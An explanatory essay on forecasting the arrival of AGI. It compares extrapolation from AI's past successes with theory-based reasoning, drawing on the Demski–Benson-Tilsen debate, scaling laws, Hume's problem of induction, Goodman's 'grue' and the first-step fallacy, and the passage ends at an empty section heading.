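# Forecasting AGI from Past Progress or from Theory: When Extrapolation Is Sound

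## Two ways to forecast the arrival of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can do. Published forecasts of its arrival range from 2028 to mid-century and beyond, and they rest on two kinds of reasoning. An inductive forecast projects an observed pattern forward, for example by inferring that AI will soon master the remaining tasks because it has mastered one after another so far. A theory-based forecast starts from an account of what intelligence requires, or of what produces progress in AI, and infers from it how near AGI is.

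The two kinds of reasoning came into conflict in November 2026. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. Business Today reported in *'Superintelligence is...'* that Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer at Meta, saw the proof as the latest step in a series. Wang's series starts in December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for teenagers. Wang thinks the hardest AIME problems take more sheer intellect than everyday engineering or business. In Wang's account, researchers spent the next two years filling in the knowledge and practical skills that the models lacked, and AI came close to solving coding. Now AI has proved a theorem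 that Wang ranks above the hardest problems of nearly every academic field. Wang concludes that AI lacks only "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation" to outperform the best people everywhere.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, did not draw that conclusion from the same proof. In a post quoted in NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), LeCun noted that no AI can yet drive a car anywhere without human help, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in 20 hours of practice. Other users replied that the teenager brings 17 years of learning to those 20 hours, and that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun also has a broader argument that does not depend on cars. In February, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun argued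 that any system that acts in the world must predict the consequences of its actions, that language models cannot do this, and that AGI therefore needs a different kind of system. If that is right, further successes in mathematics and code are weak evidence about AGI, because much of the reasoning in those fields is done in language itself.

Neither of them gave a year in these remarks, but Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65% after the November results, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. In February, LeCun thought that AGI was still years away and that language models would not lead to it.

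### What counts as AGI

Forecasts differ partly because people define AGI differently. In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), a podcast interview, Legg defines two levels. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Full AGI can do everything human minds have been able to do, such as developing a new theory in physics or composing a great symphony. Legg would test for minimal AGI in two steps. A system would first attempt a large collection of tasks for which researchers know how people typically perform, and one failure would disqualify it. A team with access to the system's internals would then spend a month or more looking for any ordinary cognitive task it still can't do.

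Forecast dates depend on how AGI is defined. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that Legg expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, which puts it in the early 2030s. AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work is closer to Legg's full AGI, so 2028 is several years too early as his forecast for it.

Surveys show the same effect on a larger scale. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2023 survey of AI experts whose median dates were 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labor. Both dates are now mostly of historical interest, but the 69-year gap between them still shows how much the wording of a question can change the answer.

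Different definitions of AGI cannot fully explain why people forecast different dates for it. Legg says that people with different dates often mean different things by AGI, and sometimes agree about what will actually happen. Demis Hassabis, another co-founder of DeepMind, also sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity. Yet according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Hassabis said in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years off, earlier than the dates Legg had given for full AGI ten months before.

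Some critics object to any definition that amounts to a list of tasks. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the term originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that high scores on known tests cannot establish such competence. Legg's second step partly answers this objection, since the testers may look for failures anywhere. LeCun rejects the term because he considers human intelligence itself highly specialized.

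A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other stated level of AI, will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution rather than a single year. In late October 2025, the forecasting site Metaculus, which pools its users' predictions, showed an estimate of October 2027 for Anthony's question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). For a stricter question about general AI, the median was June 2033, and the middle half of the distribution ran from October 2028 to June 2045. The stricter question requires, among other things, that a system reliably pass a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine, according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Someone who quotes only "2033" leaves out the forecast's one-in-four chance that such a system arrives before October 2028 and its equal chance that one has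 not arrived by June 2045.

### From trend lines to theories

Induction is inference from observed cases to unobserved ones. In its purest form, it requires no view about why a pattern holds, but few forecasters rely on pure induction. Their methods fall along a range. A bare trend line, at one end, extends the past values of some quantity. A trend with known inputs ties the quantity to something that drives it, such as computing power, and projects the driver. A causal model goes further and derives progress from inputs such as computing power, research effort and algorithms, with equations for how they combine. A theory of intelligence, at the far end, would explain what a mind must be able to do and therefore what present systems lack.

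An epidemic can illustrate the differences between the four methods, because all of them apply to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how total cases follow an S-curve, climbing slowly, then exponentially, then leveling off as the disease runs out of people to infect. Suppose a new disease reaches a town of 100,000 people and causes 100, 200, 400 and 800 new cases in the first four weeks.

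If we only extend the trend line, the number of cases keeps doubling. This gives a good forecast of 1,600 cases for week five, but the forecast of 102,400 for week eleven exceeds the town's population.

Now suppose health officials have noticed that the number of people each patient infects is proportional to the number of people residents meet. They also know that the schools will close in week five, which will halve those meetings. Each patient will then infect one other person instead of two, and cases will hold at about 800 a week. This forecast, based on a measured relation and a school calendar, predicts a change that the trend line alone misses. But it leaves out immunity, so if the schools stayed open, it would be wrong in the same way as the trend line.

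A causal model puts immunity in. If each patient would infect two people in a town where nobody was immune, and if nobody catches the disease twice, then

new cases next week = new cases this week × 2 × share of the town not yet infected.

With the schools open, the two methods compare as follows.

| Week | New cases, bare trend line | New cases, causal model |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 800 | 800 |
| 5 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
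| 7 | 6,400 | 5,700 |
| 9 | 25,600 | 15,800 |
| 10 | 51,200 | 19,600 |
| 11 | 102,400 | 16,700 |

The forecasts are nearly identical for the first few weeks. The turn after week ten follows from the equation, and a forecaster could have worked it out in week four, when the case numbers showed no sign of it.

However, the model's factor of 2 comes from the data. A theory of the disease would explain that factor by describing how the virus enters cells, how it travels between people, and how long immunity lasts. A forecaster could then judge whether a mutation might double the factor or let the virus reinfect people.

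A mutation of that kind would begin a new regime, which is a period in which the same causes, in roughly the same relation, produce a trend. The doubling in week four and the peak in week ten belong to the same regime, although the curve looks different, because the same equation with the same numbers produces both. A vaccine or a new variant changes the numbers or the equation, so a forecast based on the earlier weeks is no longer justified, even if it fitted them perfectly.

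AI forecasters are somewhere in the middle of this range. In Astral Codex Ten's rough breakdown, they understand how data centers work and what they cost to build, are unsure how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data, and do not know what intelligence is or why some of the regularities in AI hold at all. They also have no count of what remains between present systems and AGI, which would be the equivalent of the town's 100,000 inhabitants. LeCun claims to know one large missing item, while Wang's argument implies that little of importance is missing.

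### How developers train AI systems and measure them

Most of this dispute concerns large language models, the kind of system behind Claude and ChatGPT. Developers train them in three stages. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski argues for short timelines and assigns each stage a different limit.

In the first stage, developers train a neural network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text, so the model's ability is limited to roughly the level of work that people can produce in bulk. In the second stage, people rate the model's answers, a second network learns to imitate their ratings, and developers adjust the model toward answers that score well. People can often recognize a better answer than they could have written, so this stage raises the limit to the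 level of work that people can judge. In practice the limit is lower, because raters work quickly and the second network copies them imperfectly.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can score quickly and automatically, such as code with tests or a formal proof. The model makes many attempts, reasoning step by step, and developers reinforce the reasoning that led to correct results. OpenAI made this method prominent in September 2024 with o1, its first "reasoning model." Human judgment no longer sets the limit on checkable tasks, but it is much less clear how far the gains spread to work that no computer can score. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, Rob Wiblin counts this among the four main questions dividing people who expect superintelligence in 2028 from people who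 expect it in 15 to 25 years. Wiblin knew of no published measurement that would settle it, though the AI companies may have their own.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The AIME contest has served as one. A benchmark is saturated when it is so easy that it no longer distinguishes strong models, and researchers then have to build a harder one. The research organization Epoch AI gets around this by combining about 40 benchmarks into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. In Wiblin's interpretation, the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024 and two to three times faster after reasoning models appeared. Other ways of analyzing the data give a smaller acceleration.

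Scaling laws describe something more basic than benchmark scores. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's prediction error to its size, its data and the computing power that goes into training it. For computing power alone, a common form is

L = E + A / C^α,

where L is the average error in predicting text, C is the computing power, E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. The returns diminish steeply. If α is 0.05, for instance, ten times the computing power cuts the removable part of the error by only about 11%. In the terms of the epidemic, this is a trend with a known input. Developers can use it to estimate how well a larger model will predict text before they pay to train it, but the formula leaves open which new tasks that model will be able to do.

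### AI in December 2026

The newest frontier model (one of the most capable available) is OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, judges it to be highly intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. Progress has been fastest in mathematics. A computer checked the Riemann proof in the language Lean, and Lean's maintainers have verified the proof; one week before its release, forecasters still expected a proof around 2035, according to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In software, Wiblin reported in July that the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, but did badly at running a small business. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* allows that superintelligence may be close, but also that the ability behind the proof may not extend far beyond mathematics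 and code. Executives at Nvidia and OpenAI have said that AGI is already here. Legg called that premature in September, as CNA reported in *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

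## The argument from AI's record of successes

Wang's series, from a contest for teenagers to the Riemann hypothesis, is one version of an argument that people more often assume than state. An opponent wrote it out. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who worries about AI causing human extinction, debated Abram Demski in 2025 because he could not see how Demski and others had become confident that AGI was only a few years away. He had often asked such people to spell out their reasoning, mostly without success, so he did it for them:

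1. AI systems now perform many tasks that they could not perform before.
2. They may still do much worse on truly novel or creative tasks.
3. Current research will very soon produce systems that succeed on those tasks too, by induction from the successes in step 1.

Benson-Tilsen thought this version of the argument was too kind to many of the people he had talked to, who deny that novel tasks differ from familiar ones. Demski accepts that they differ. He could use a language model as an interactive textbook to learn category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, but the model made basic mistakes as soon as he asked it to apply the theory in an unfamiliar way. AI has become far better at mathematics since then, as the Riemann proof shows, but the argument has the same structure whichever tasks count as novel at the time.

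### The missing premise

Step 3 does not follow from the other two. A run of successes on familiar tasks supports a forecast of more successes on familiar tasks, and to reach the novel ones the argument needs something extra. Benson-Tilsen calls it an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. He suggests three candidates, and allows that someone may hold more than one:

- The tasks that AI succeeds at have themselves been getting more novel and creative, and this trend will continue.
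- Current systems are not very creative, but they don't need to be. They only have to help human researchers reach creative AI within the next couple of years.
- Current systems are already fully creative, so step 2 is false.

Each candidate needs different evidence. Showing a trend toward novelty requires a measure of novelty that has been rising. The claim about helping researchers requires an estimate of how much work remains and how much AI speeds it up. The claim that AI is already creative requires examples.

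Benson-Tilsen's central question is what justifies the induction, and he ruled out "obviously" as an answer. His idea of creativity helps explain the question. In his view, children work out what a chair is largely on their own and learn the word afterward, while language models get the concept from people who already had it. Reinventing an idea that someone else had first also counts as creativity in this sense. If he is right, AI could keep mastering new tasks for years by copying, and this would tell us little about whether it can form ideas of its own.

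Benson-Tilsen's 2023 essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* describes two common ways around this demand. Some people say that the old obstacles to AGI have fallen and that they see no new ones, so it could arrive at any time. Others name one last missing ingredient, such as memory or continual learning, and expect AGI once someone supplies it. He replies to both that seeing nothing to stop a bridge from holding weight is not enough, because an engineer has to know how it will carry the load.

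Benson-Tilsen grants that some things work without such knowledge. Animal breeders, for example, get results while understanding almost nothing about the insides of their animals. But breeders choose among animals that evolution has already made to work, and he thinks AI developers have nothing comparable to choose from.

### Demski's defense

Demski began by comparing language models with stages of schooling.

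| Model | Date | Level, in Demski's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | Elementary school |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | Middle school |
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | High school |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Undergraduate, in all majors at once |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Graduate school, in all majors at once |

If AI keeps improving at a similar pace, it will soon surpass the best people in every field. Demski himself calls this argument naive, and points out that GPT-4 did very well on the math SAT while making elementary-school mistakes in arithmetic. The steps on his scale took 8, 16, 33 and 12 months, so there is no steady pace to extend. The levels are also impressions rather than measurements. Later in the debate, Demski also finds a similar chart roughly right, although it puts GPT-4 level with a smart high schooler, a stage below its place on his own scale. And since schooling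 ends with graduate school, the scale cannot show how far beyond that level the best people in every field are.

Demski also thought it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around the human level. Benson-Tilsen replied that it would not be a coincidence, because language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and so their progress could well stop somewhere in the human range. Demski accepted this and said it invalidated the school-grade argument as he had written it.

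Demski's considered argument rests on the three stages of training, each with a higher limit than the one before. OpenAI added the second stage with ChatGPT in November 2022 and the third less than two years later, and he infers that the leading companies will find another method when the current one stops producing gains. This is still an induction, but from changes of method instead of mastered tasks. The objection about human data therefore doesn't apply, but the induction rests on only two cases.

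One possibility raised in the debate for the next limit is the "deductive closure" of human knowledge, meaning everything that follows from some combination of what people already know. A model that reached it would outdo every human expert on questions that call for expertise more than originality. One commenter objected that the deductive closure of the axioms of mathematics contains every provable theorem, which is more than even a superintelligence could work through. Demski agreed that he should have put a bound on the computation. He sets a higher limit by adding whatever one can infer from known cases by induction. His evidence is an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, in which a language model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write out the function's code. Benson-Tilsen thinks the model only attached a label to elements it already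 had, but he wants to know where such elements come from.

Benson-Tilsen and Demski also disagree about the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on roughly as much language as a person learns from. Entrants reached about the level of GPT-2. Benson-Tilsen concludes only that such models are much worse than the usual kind. Demski finds the result more significant. He used to think that language models need so much data because they cannot represent human concepts, and on that view even GPT-2's level should have been out of reach. The result does count against that view, but it doesn't show how much further the same methods could go, since nobody had tried them with a large budget.

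In the debate's best-known image, Demski compares AI progress to water rising behind a dam. The water was less than an inch deep for a long time, but it has been rising exponentially and is now several feet deep. He worries that it will soon overflow. His imagined opponent says that the rise has always been exponential, the dam is very high, and it would be a big coincidence to be alive just when the water reaches the top. Demski offers the comparison as an intuition and admits that people disagree about how high the water is and what it represents.

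Benson-Tilsen accepts the image and adds a second dam upstream, which stands for the store of human writing that developers have fed into language models. In this version, someone recently opened the upstream dam, first a little and then all the way, which explains the sudden rise, and it cannot open any further. There may be dams on other tributaries, but nobody knows how many there are or when they will open. Demski replies that much of the water from the opened dam may still be on its way, or that the water may burst another dam by letting researchers gather and apply everything they already know about AI.

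That last reply leads to his claim that AI only has to automate AI research, which may be the most important part of his case. Companies are concentrating on programming and agents, which they need to automate their own work, so AI could remain worse than people at many things and still speed up the search for whatever is missing. According to Demski, AI research has long suffered from the delay between having an idea and building it. A professor's plan for an artificial mind may take several generations of graduate students 30 years to carry out. If AI cut that to a few weeks, people could test all the untried ideas in the literature, and would come up with better ones because they would quickly learn what works.

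Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI can speed up the relevant research, but doubts that it will more than double the pace. He thinks the research needs ideas of a kind that most researchers never have, and that extra time does not produce proportionally more of them. He also thinks that companies such as OpenAI are working on something else, so doing that work three times faster would not help. Demski asks why these ideas should be so rare, since a typical algorithm gets 10 or 100 times faster once someone tries to improve it, and AI researchers can try an idea and see whether it works.

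### The case for a spread-out forecast

Benson-Tilsen also set out his own argument in numbered steps, in the hope of learning which one Demski rejects.

1. *General intelligence probably requires several algorithmic ideas.* Demski agrees, but expects them to be easier to find than Benson-Tilsen does.
2. *A piece of silicon does not embody those ideas by default, just as a pile of steel is not by default a bridge.* Demski agrees, but a bridge becomes much more likely once people are trying to build one.
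3. *So, before we look at the evidence, general intelligence is probably a long way off.* Demski thinks this does not follow, and asks whether the same reasoning would have shown that bridges were a long way off.
4. *No strong body of evidence shows that we have all or most of the ideas.* Demski answers that he can talk to his computer as he would to a person. He thinks both of them would call that strong evidence, if it weren't for the possibility that conversation needs less general intelligence than people used to assume.
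5. *So we should be fairly uninformed about the date, though leaning somewhat toward earlier ones.*
6. *An uninformed forecast is spread over a long period, which means long timelines.*

Demski did not answer the last two steps separately, but his forecast has a different shape. He puts much of his probability before 2030 and expects the yearly chance to drop sharply after that, mainly because spending on computing power cannot keep growing at its present rate. Benson-Tilsen finds the sudden drop hard to understand, because if AGI needs more than the next increase in computing power, it might need a little more ingenuity, a moderate amount, or a lot. Demski answers that funding could run out quickly, while doubts about the method would build gradually.

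In the comments, one reader defended the step about bridges by noting that at most times when there were no bridges, they were indeed a long way off. Demski replied that a starting assumption so skeptical that it rules out steel beams ever forming a bridge would also rule out nearly everything in the modern world. Before using it to forecast AI, we would have to adjust it for living on a planet with intelligent life, a few decades into a computing revolution, and nobody knows how to do that precisely. This weakens the third step as an independent argument. The fourth matters more, because if we had good evidence that we already had the ideas, it would not matter how unlikely they had once seemed.

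Beneath the fourth step is a disagreement about whether current methods and training data contain what general intelligence needs, which Demski marked as a probable crux for both of them. Benson-Tilsen argues that the important part is missing from the data. Mathematicians publish the finished proof but leave out the false starts, half-formed combinations of ideas and small habits of judgment that led to it, and most could not describe these if they tried. Demski concedes that models don't recreate an author's mind from the author's prose, but he expects training to fill the gap. He argues that a model that keeps getting better at proving theorems must at some point start inventing abstractions for the problem it is working on, because memorized tactics will no longer be enough.

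### What the probabilities refer to

The two men gave probabilities for several different events. The probabilities below come from the debate and its comments, except the last two, which come from *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*.

| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Demski, as Benson-Tilsen understood him at the start | General intelligence that improves itself fast and without limit, by 2029 | About 50% |
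| Demski, during the debate | AGI by 2030 | 60% |
| Demski, during the debate | Superintelligence by 2030, if training runs keep growing and nothing else changes | At most 10% |
| Demski, near the end | An intelligence explosion before 2030 | About 30%, down from 50% |
| Benson-Tilsen, during the debate | AGI by 2030 from the kind of work OpenAI and similar companies do | Between 0.1% and 4% |
| Benson-Tilsen, in the comments | AGI by the end of 2030 | 0.5% to 1% |
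| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI within 10 to 15 years | 3% to 10% |
| Benson-Tilsen, 2023 | AGI by about 2075 | 50% |

Demski uses "superintelligence" for AI that can do almost anything better than people can, and an intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which AI improves AI. Benson-Tilsen's AGI is a system that could change the world as much as humanity has, and in the same way, by learning how to find things out and using the results to build powerful technology. So both forecast something well beyond Legg's minimal AGI.

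Demski lowered his estimate after working through the years to 2030. Companies had changed their training method about once every two years, which left time for one or two more changes before AI would have to take over much of the research. For an intelligence explosion to happen before 2030, either those changes would have to be enough, or growth in computing power alone would have to be enough before the money ran out around 2028. He wasn't sure either was plausible. In his closing remarks he gave 30% again, but for a looser event. He imagined AI mostly working for programming and mathematics by 2027, and people then using it to build strongly superhuman AI "in a few more years," which could be after 2030.

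### The whack-a-mole objection

Mateusz Bagiński, who attended an earlier live discussion between Demski and Benson-Tilsen, raised a different objection. Demski had a plausible remedy for every shortcoming of language models that Benson-Tilsen named. Bagiński compared this to a familiar exchange about AI safety, in which a pessimist keeps naming dangers and an optimist keeps explaining how to avoid them, until the pessimist asks the optimist to generalize. If new dangers keep appearing, we should expect more that nobody has thought of. Likewise, if shortcomings of language models keep appearing, we should expect others that nobody has identified, and fixing the known ones shows nothing about those. A confident forecast of superintelligence would then require a systematic understanding of intelligence that covers the unknown shortcomings too.

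Demski replied that failure has different consequences in safety research and capabilities research. The first danger that people miss in a superintelligent system may kill them, so safety researchers might get only one try. Capabilities researchers can fail and try again as often as they like. They don't need a general solution, since they can fix problems one at a time until none are left. They also don't have to fix every problem themselves, because AI might become good enough to take over the work.

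Bagiński clarified in the comments that the separate shortcomings may keep appearing because of some common cause in current AI, which patching them one at a time is unlikely to remove. Retrying might still work given unlimited time. But the claim under debate was a probability of at least 60% by 2030, which limits the time available even if the number of tries is unlimited.

This seems right. Suppose, for example, that companies fix four serious shortcomings a year. If eight remain, they will finish in two years, and if 80 remain, they will need 20. The record so far is the same run of quick successes in both cases. The retry argument is therefore a good reason to think that developers will get there eventually, but a weak reason to expect any particular date. Demski's best answer is that each fix also makes the AI stronger, which speeds up the work, and that researchers working on small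 problems may find the common cause. In the example, a pace that doubled every year would clear 80 shortcomings in under five years. A short timeline based on this argument depends on the speedup, and the number of past successes is little evidence for it.

### The first-step fallacy

The argument and the objection to it are nearly as old as AI research. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that their abilities would grow rapidly until they could handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. His most famous forecast is that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do." People often date it to 1965, when Simon published *The shape of automation for men and management*,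 but Muehlhauser (2016), a study of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, traces it to 1960.

Muehlhauser warns against reading too much into that sentence, because in the same passage Simon expects people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services. This makes it unclear whether Simon was describing human-level AI. But by "advantage" Simon meant comparative advantage, which determines the jobs that employers leave to people even when machines could do them. The caveat therefore qualifies his forecast about employment more than his forecast about technology, and in 1980 no machine came close to doing every kind of work that a person can do.

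The early optimists also relied on an unstated premise. According to a history that Muehlhauser quotes, they believed that whoever understood the essence of great chess playing would understand the core of human intellect. If so, progress in chess would have been progress toward everything else. But programs came to beat the best players by searching through enormous numbers of possible moves, which did not help them with conversation or common sense.

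The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this kind of reasoning from the 1960s onward and called it the first-step fallacy. He took the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and had argued in *A Demonstration of the Non-Feasibility of Fully-Automatic High-Quality Machine Translation* (1959) that its main goal was out of reach. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI." Under this belief, any improvement counts as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

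It is a mistake to call something a first step before knowing that there is a path. In *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012), Dreyfus writes that the idea of a first step already includes a successful last step, and that there may be a serious unnoticed problem further along. Early AI had such a problem, the combinatorial explosion. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 *Fortune* article which reports that researchers who tried to go beyond a simple system usually ran into it. If a program has ten options at each stage of a problem, for instance, a five-stage problem has 100,000 possible solutions, and a 20-stage problem has 100 billion billion. A method could work perfectly on the small problem, with no sign of trouble, and be useless on the large one.

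Muehlhauser found Dreyfus's original 1965 report largely correct about the methods of that decade, and for roughly the right reasons. Researchers at the time hardly engaged with it, apart from a few replies such as *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), a memo by Seymour Papert subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies." But Dreyfus often wrote that digital computers could not do something when he meant computers programmed in the style of the 1960s. Bar-Hillel's verdict on translation has likewise held up only in part, since Mitchell lists translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that turned out to be relatively easy for machines. Both critics saw that the methods of their time would fail, but this gave no reason to think that other methods would fail too.

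By 2012 Dreyfus was making a stronger claim, that there is no reason to think we are making progress toward AI at all. The fallacy does not support that claim, because it shows only that early success does not guarantee later success. Early success can still be evidence. The monkey example works because we know how far away the moon is and that trees stop growing long before they reach it. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how far language models are from AGI, so calling them a tall tree assumes the conclusion as much as calling them a first step.

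### Which premises carry the weight

Nobody in the debate disputes that AI keeps mastering new tasks, so the argument depends on the premises that connect those tasks to AGI. The most direct premise is that AI is becoming more creative. Demski thinks that models in 2025 were slightly creative and would therefore become more so, but at the end of the debate Benson-Tilsen was still asking for a justification of both the claim and the inference. Demski complains that people tend to redefine creativity as whatever AI cannot do yet. One way to prevent this is to say in advance what would count as creative. Benson-Tilsen predicted that for the next few years language models probably would not come up with many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match the models of 2025 using 300 times less data. When a commenter later pointed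 to AI solutions of open problems, he said that they had changed his mind very little, because proving something new is a much broader category than inventing a concept that others take up. The Riemann proof is a far greater achievement than those solutions, but his test is still whether mathematicians adopt new concepts from it.

In the comments, Cole Wyeth chose an easier test. Wyeth thought the main weakness of language models was that they couldn't act competently over long periods, and promised to put at least 75% on short timelines if the models could handle realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours. A year later Wiblin reported 12 to 24 hours, which nearly meets the test, depending on how realistic the tasks are. But Benson-Tilsen had said from the start that he didn't consider this kind of competence a strong sign of AGI.

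The claim about automating research still depends partly on whether AI is creative. Demski concedes that if current models had no creativity, they could not, on some definitions of the word, set off a wave of innovation. His fallback is that people supply the ideas and AI only finds, combines and implements them. This could work if most of the ideas that AGI needs are already in the literature, but faster implementation would help much less if several of them have yet to occur to anyone.

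The argument's claim that AGI will come soon depends on an estimate of what remains to be discovered. Benson-Tilsen says that a short timeline requires both that the companies are making the relevant kind of progress and that they are already close. AI's record of successes is some evidence for the first condition but very little evidence about the second, for the same reason that we can't infer from a run of fixed shortcomings how many are left.

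Benson-Tilsen's own forecast needs such an estimate too. He presents long timelines as the result of being uninformed, but his near-term probability is lower than ignorance alone would justify. Suppose the chance of AGI were the same every year, with a 50% chance of its arriving by 2075, the median he gave in 2023. The chance of AGI between mid-2025 and the end of 2030 would then be about 7%, but he puts it at 1% or less. The difference comes from his belief that important ideas are missing and that people cannot find them in a few years, which is a claim about what intelligence requires. He supports it with examples of what language models did badly in 2023 and 2025, and with the observation that complicated things do not build themselves.

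## What makes an induction reliable

Benson-Tilsen asked what justifies the step from AI's past successes to its future ones. The Scottish philosopher David Hume raised the same question about all such steps in 1739. We expect the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did, which seems to assume that cases we have not observed resemble the ones we have. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* sets out Hume's argument that nothing can support this assumption. Logic alone can't, because we can imagine without contradiction that the course of nature changes, and experience can't, because every argument from experience already relies on the assumption. Hume concluded that we expect more of the same out of habit rather than reason.

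Bertrand Russell argues in *On Induction* (1912) that we have experience only of "past futures." Even if these have always resembled the past, the question is whether future ones will too.

Hume's problem affects all inductions equally, so it is no more a reason to doubt that AI will keep mastering tasks than to doubt that the sun will rise tomorrow. Forecasters instead need to know why some inductions deserve more trust than others.

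Russell gives an example of an induction that deserved little confidence. A chicken expects food when it sees the man who has fed it every day of its life, until one day he wrings its neck. By a simple count of cases, the chicken had the most reason for confidence on its last morning. Russell does not give the man's motive, but presumably he fed the chicken in order to eat it. In that case the feedings and the killing had the same cause, and each meal brought the killing closer. An owner who never meant to kill the chicken could have fed it just as regularly, so a longer record would not have helped the chicken unless it also knew why the man was feeding it.

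We expect the sun to rise tomorrow not only because it always has, but also because the earth is a rotating body, and such bodies keep rotating unless something interferes. As Russell points out, we have more evidence for the laws of motion than for the sunrise, because the sunrise is only one of countless cases that fit them. We can also work out from the laws what could prevent a sunrise, such as a large body striking the earth and stopping its rotation. Hume's question applies to the laws too, since we can ask why they should hold tomorrow, but someone who knows the cause of a pattern at least knows what could end it.

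### Two descriptions of AI's record

Even a perfect record does not determine which pattern we should extend. In the 1950s the American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this with an invented word, "grue," whose definition depends on a future date, such as the start of 2030. A thing examined before that date is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue.

Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the record fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The two hypotheses differ only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2030, which would be green under the first and blue under the second. Neither hypothesis requires any emerald to change color.

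The form of their definitions can't settle whether we should use "green" or "grue" for predictions, because either word needs a date if we define it using the other. Goodman showed this by adding a second word, "bleen," for things that are blue if someone examines them before T and green otherwise. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would find "green" strange, because they would have to define a green thing as one that is grue and examined before T, or bleen and not examined before T.

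AI's record of successes also fits two descriptions:

- *Broad:* AI masters whatever task researchers take up.
- *Narrow:* AI masters tasks that come with ample examples to learn from or an automatic way to check the results.

The broad and narrow descriptions both fit translation, school exams, programming, contest mathematics and the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They differ on work that AI has not yet mastered and that has few examples and no automatic check, such as running a company for ten years or deciding which scientific question is worth a career. If the broad description is right, AI will eventually master these tasks too, whereas if the narrow one is right, it won't until someone supplies the examples or the checks.

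Each description can also become impossible to refute if its supporters leave it vague. AI was still bad at running a small business in July 2026, so supporters of the broad description have to add "eventually," and then no failure so far counts against them. Supporters of the narrow description have to say how many examples are ample. Otherwise they can explain any success or failure by claiming afterward that there were or weren't enough examples.

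Researchers and developers prefer tasks they can score, which makes it harder to tell the descriptions apart. Most of the well-documented successes are therefore on tasks that the narrow description covers, and they would be whichever description were true. More successes on such tasks would not solve the problem, just as a pollster who calls only people with landlines cannot correct the sample by calling more of them.

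The narrow description, unlike "grue," follows from one account of how training works. Benson-Tilsen contrasts training with evolution, which selects on the whole organism. A genetic change that improves a mind over 20 years can therefore spread whether it affects mental operations that take half a second or five years. AI developers mostly optimize for individual tasks that are short, explicit and similar to one another. The point about length has weakened since 2025, because models can now handle software tasks that take a person many hours. But the points about explicitness and similarity still stand, because computers can test much of that software automatically.

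Demski's view also has some factual support, since larger models generally learn more from the same amount of data. He suggests thinking of current models as a parrot trained on the whole internet, which might do well on textbook examples but generalize badly simply because its brain is small. If so, models would need fewer examples as they grew, and the narrow description would gradually become the broad one. Developers can also produce examples and checks for new kinds of work. AI might then master everything even if the narrow description is right, but the pace would depend on how quickly people could produce them, which the past record does not show.

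### Facts that license an induction

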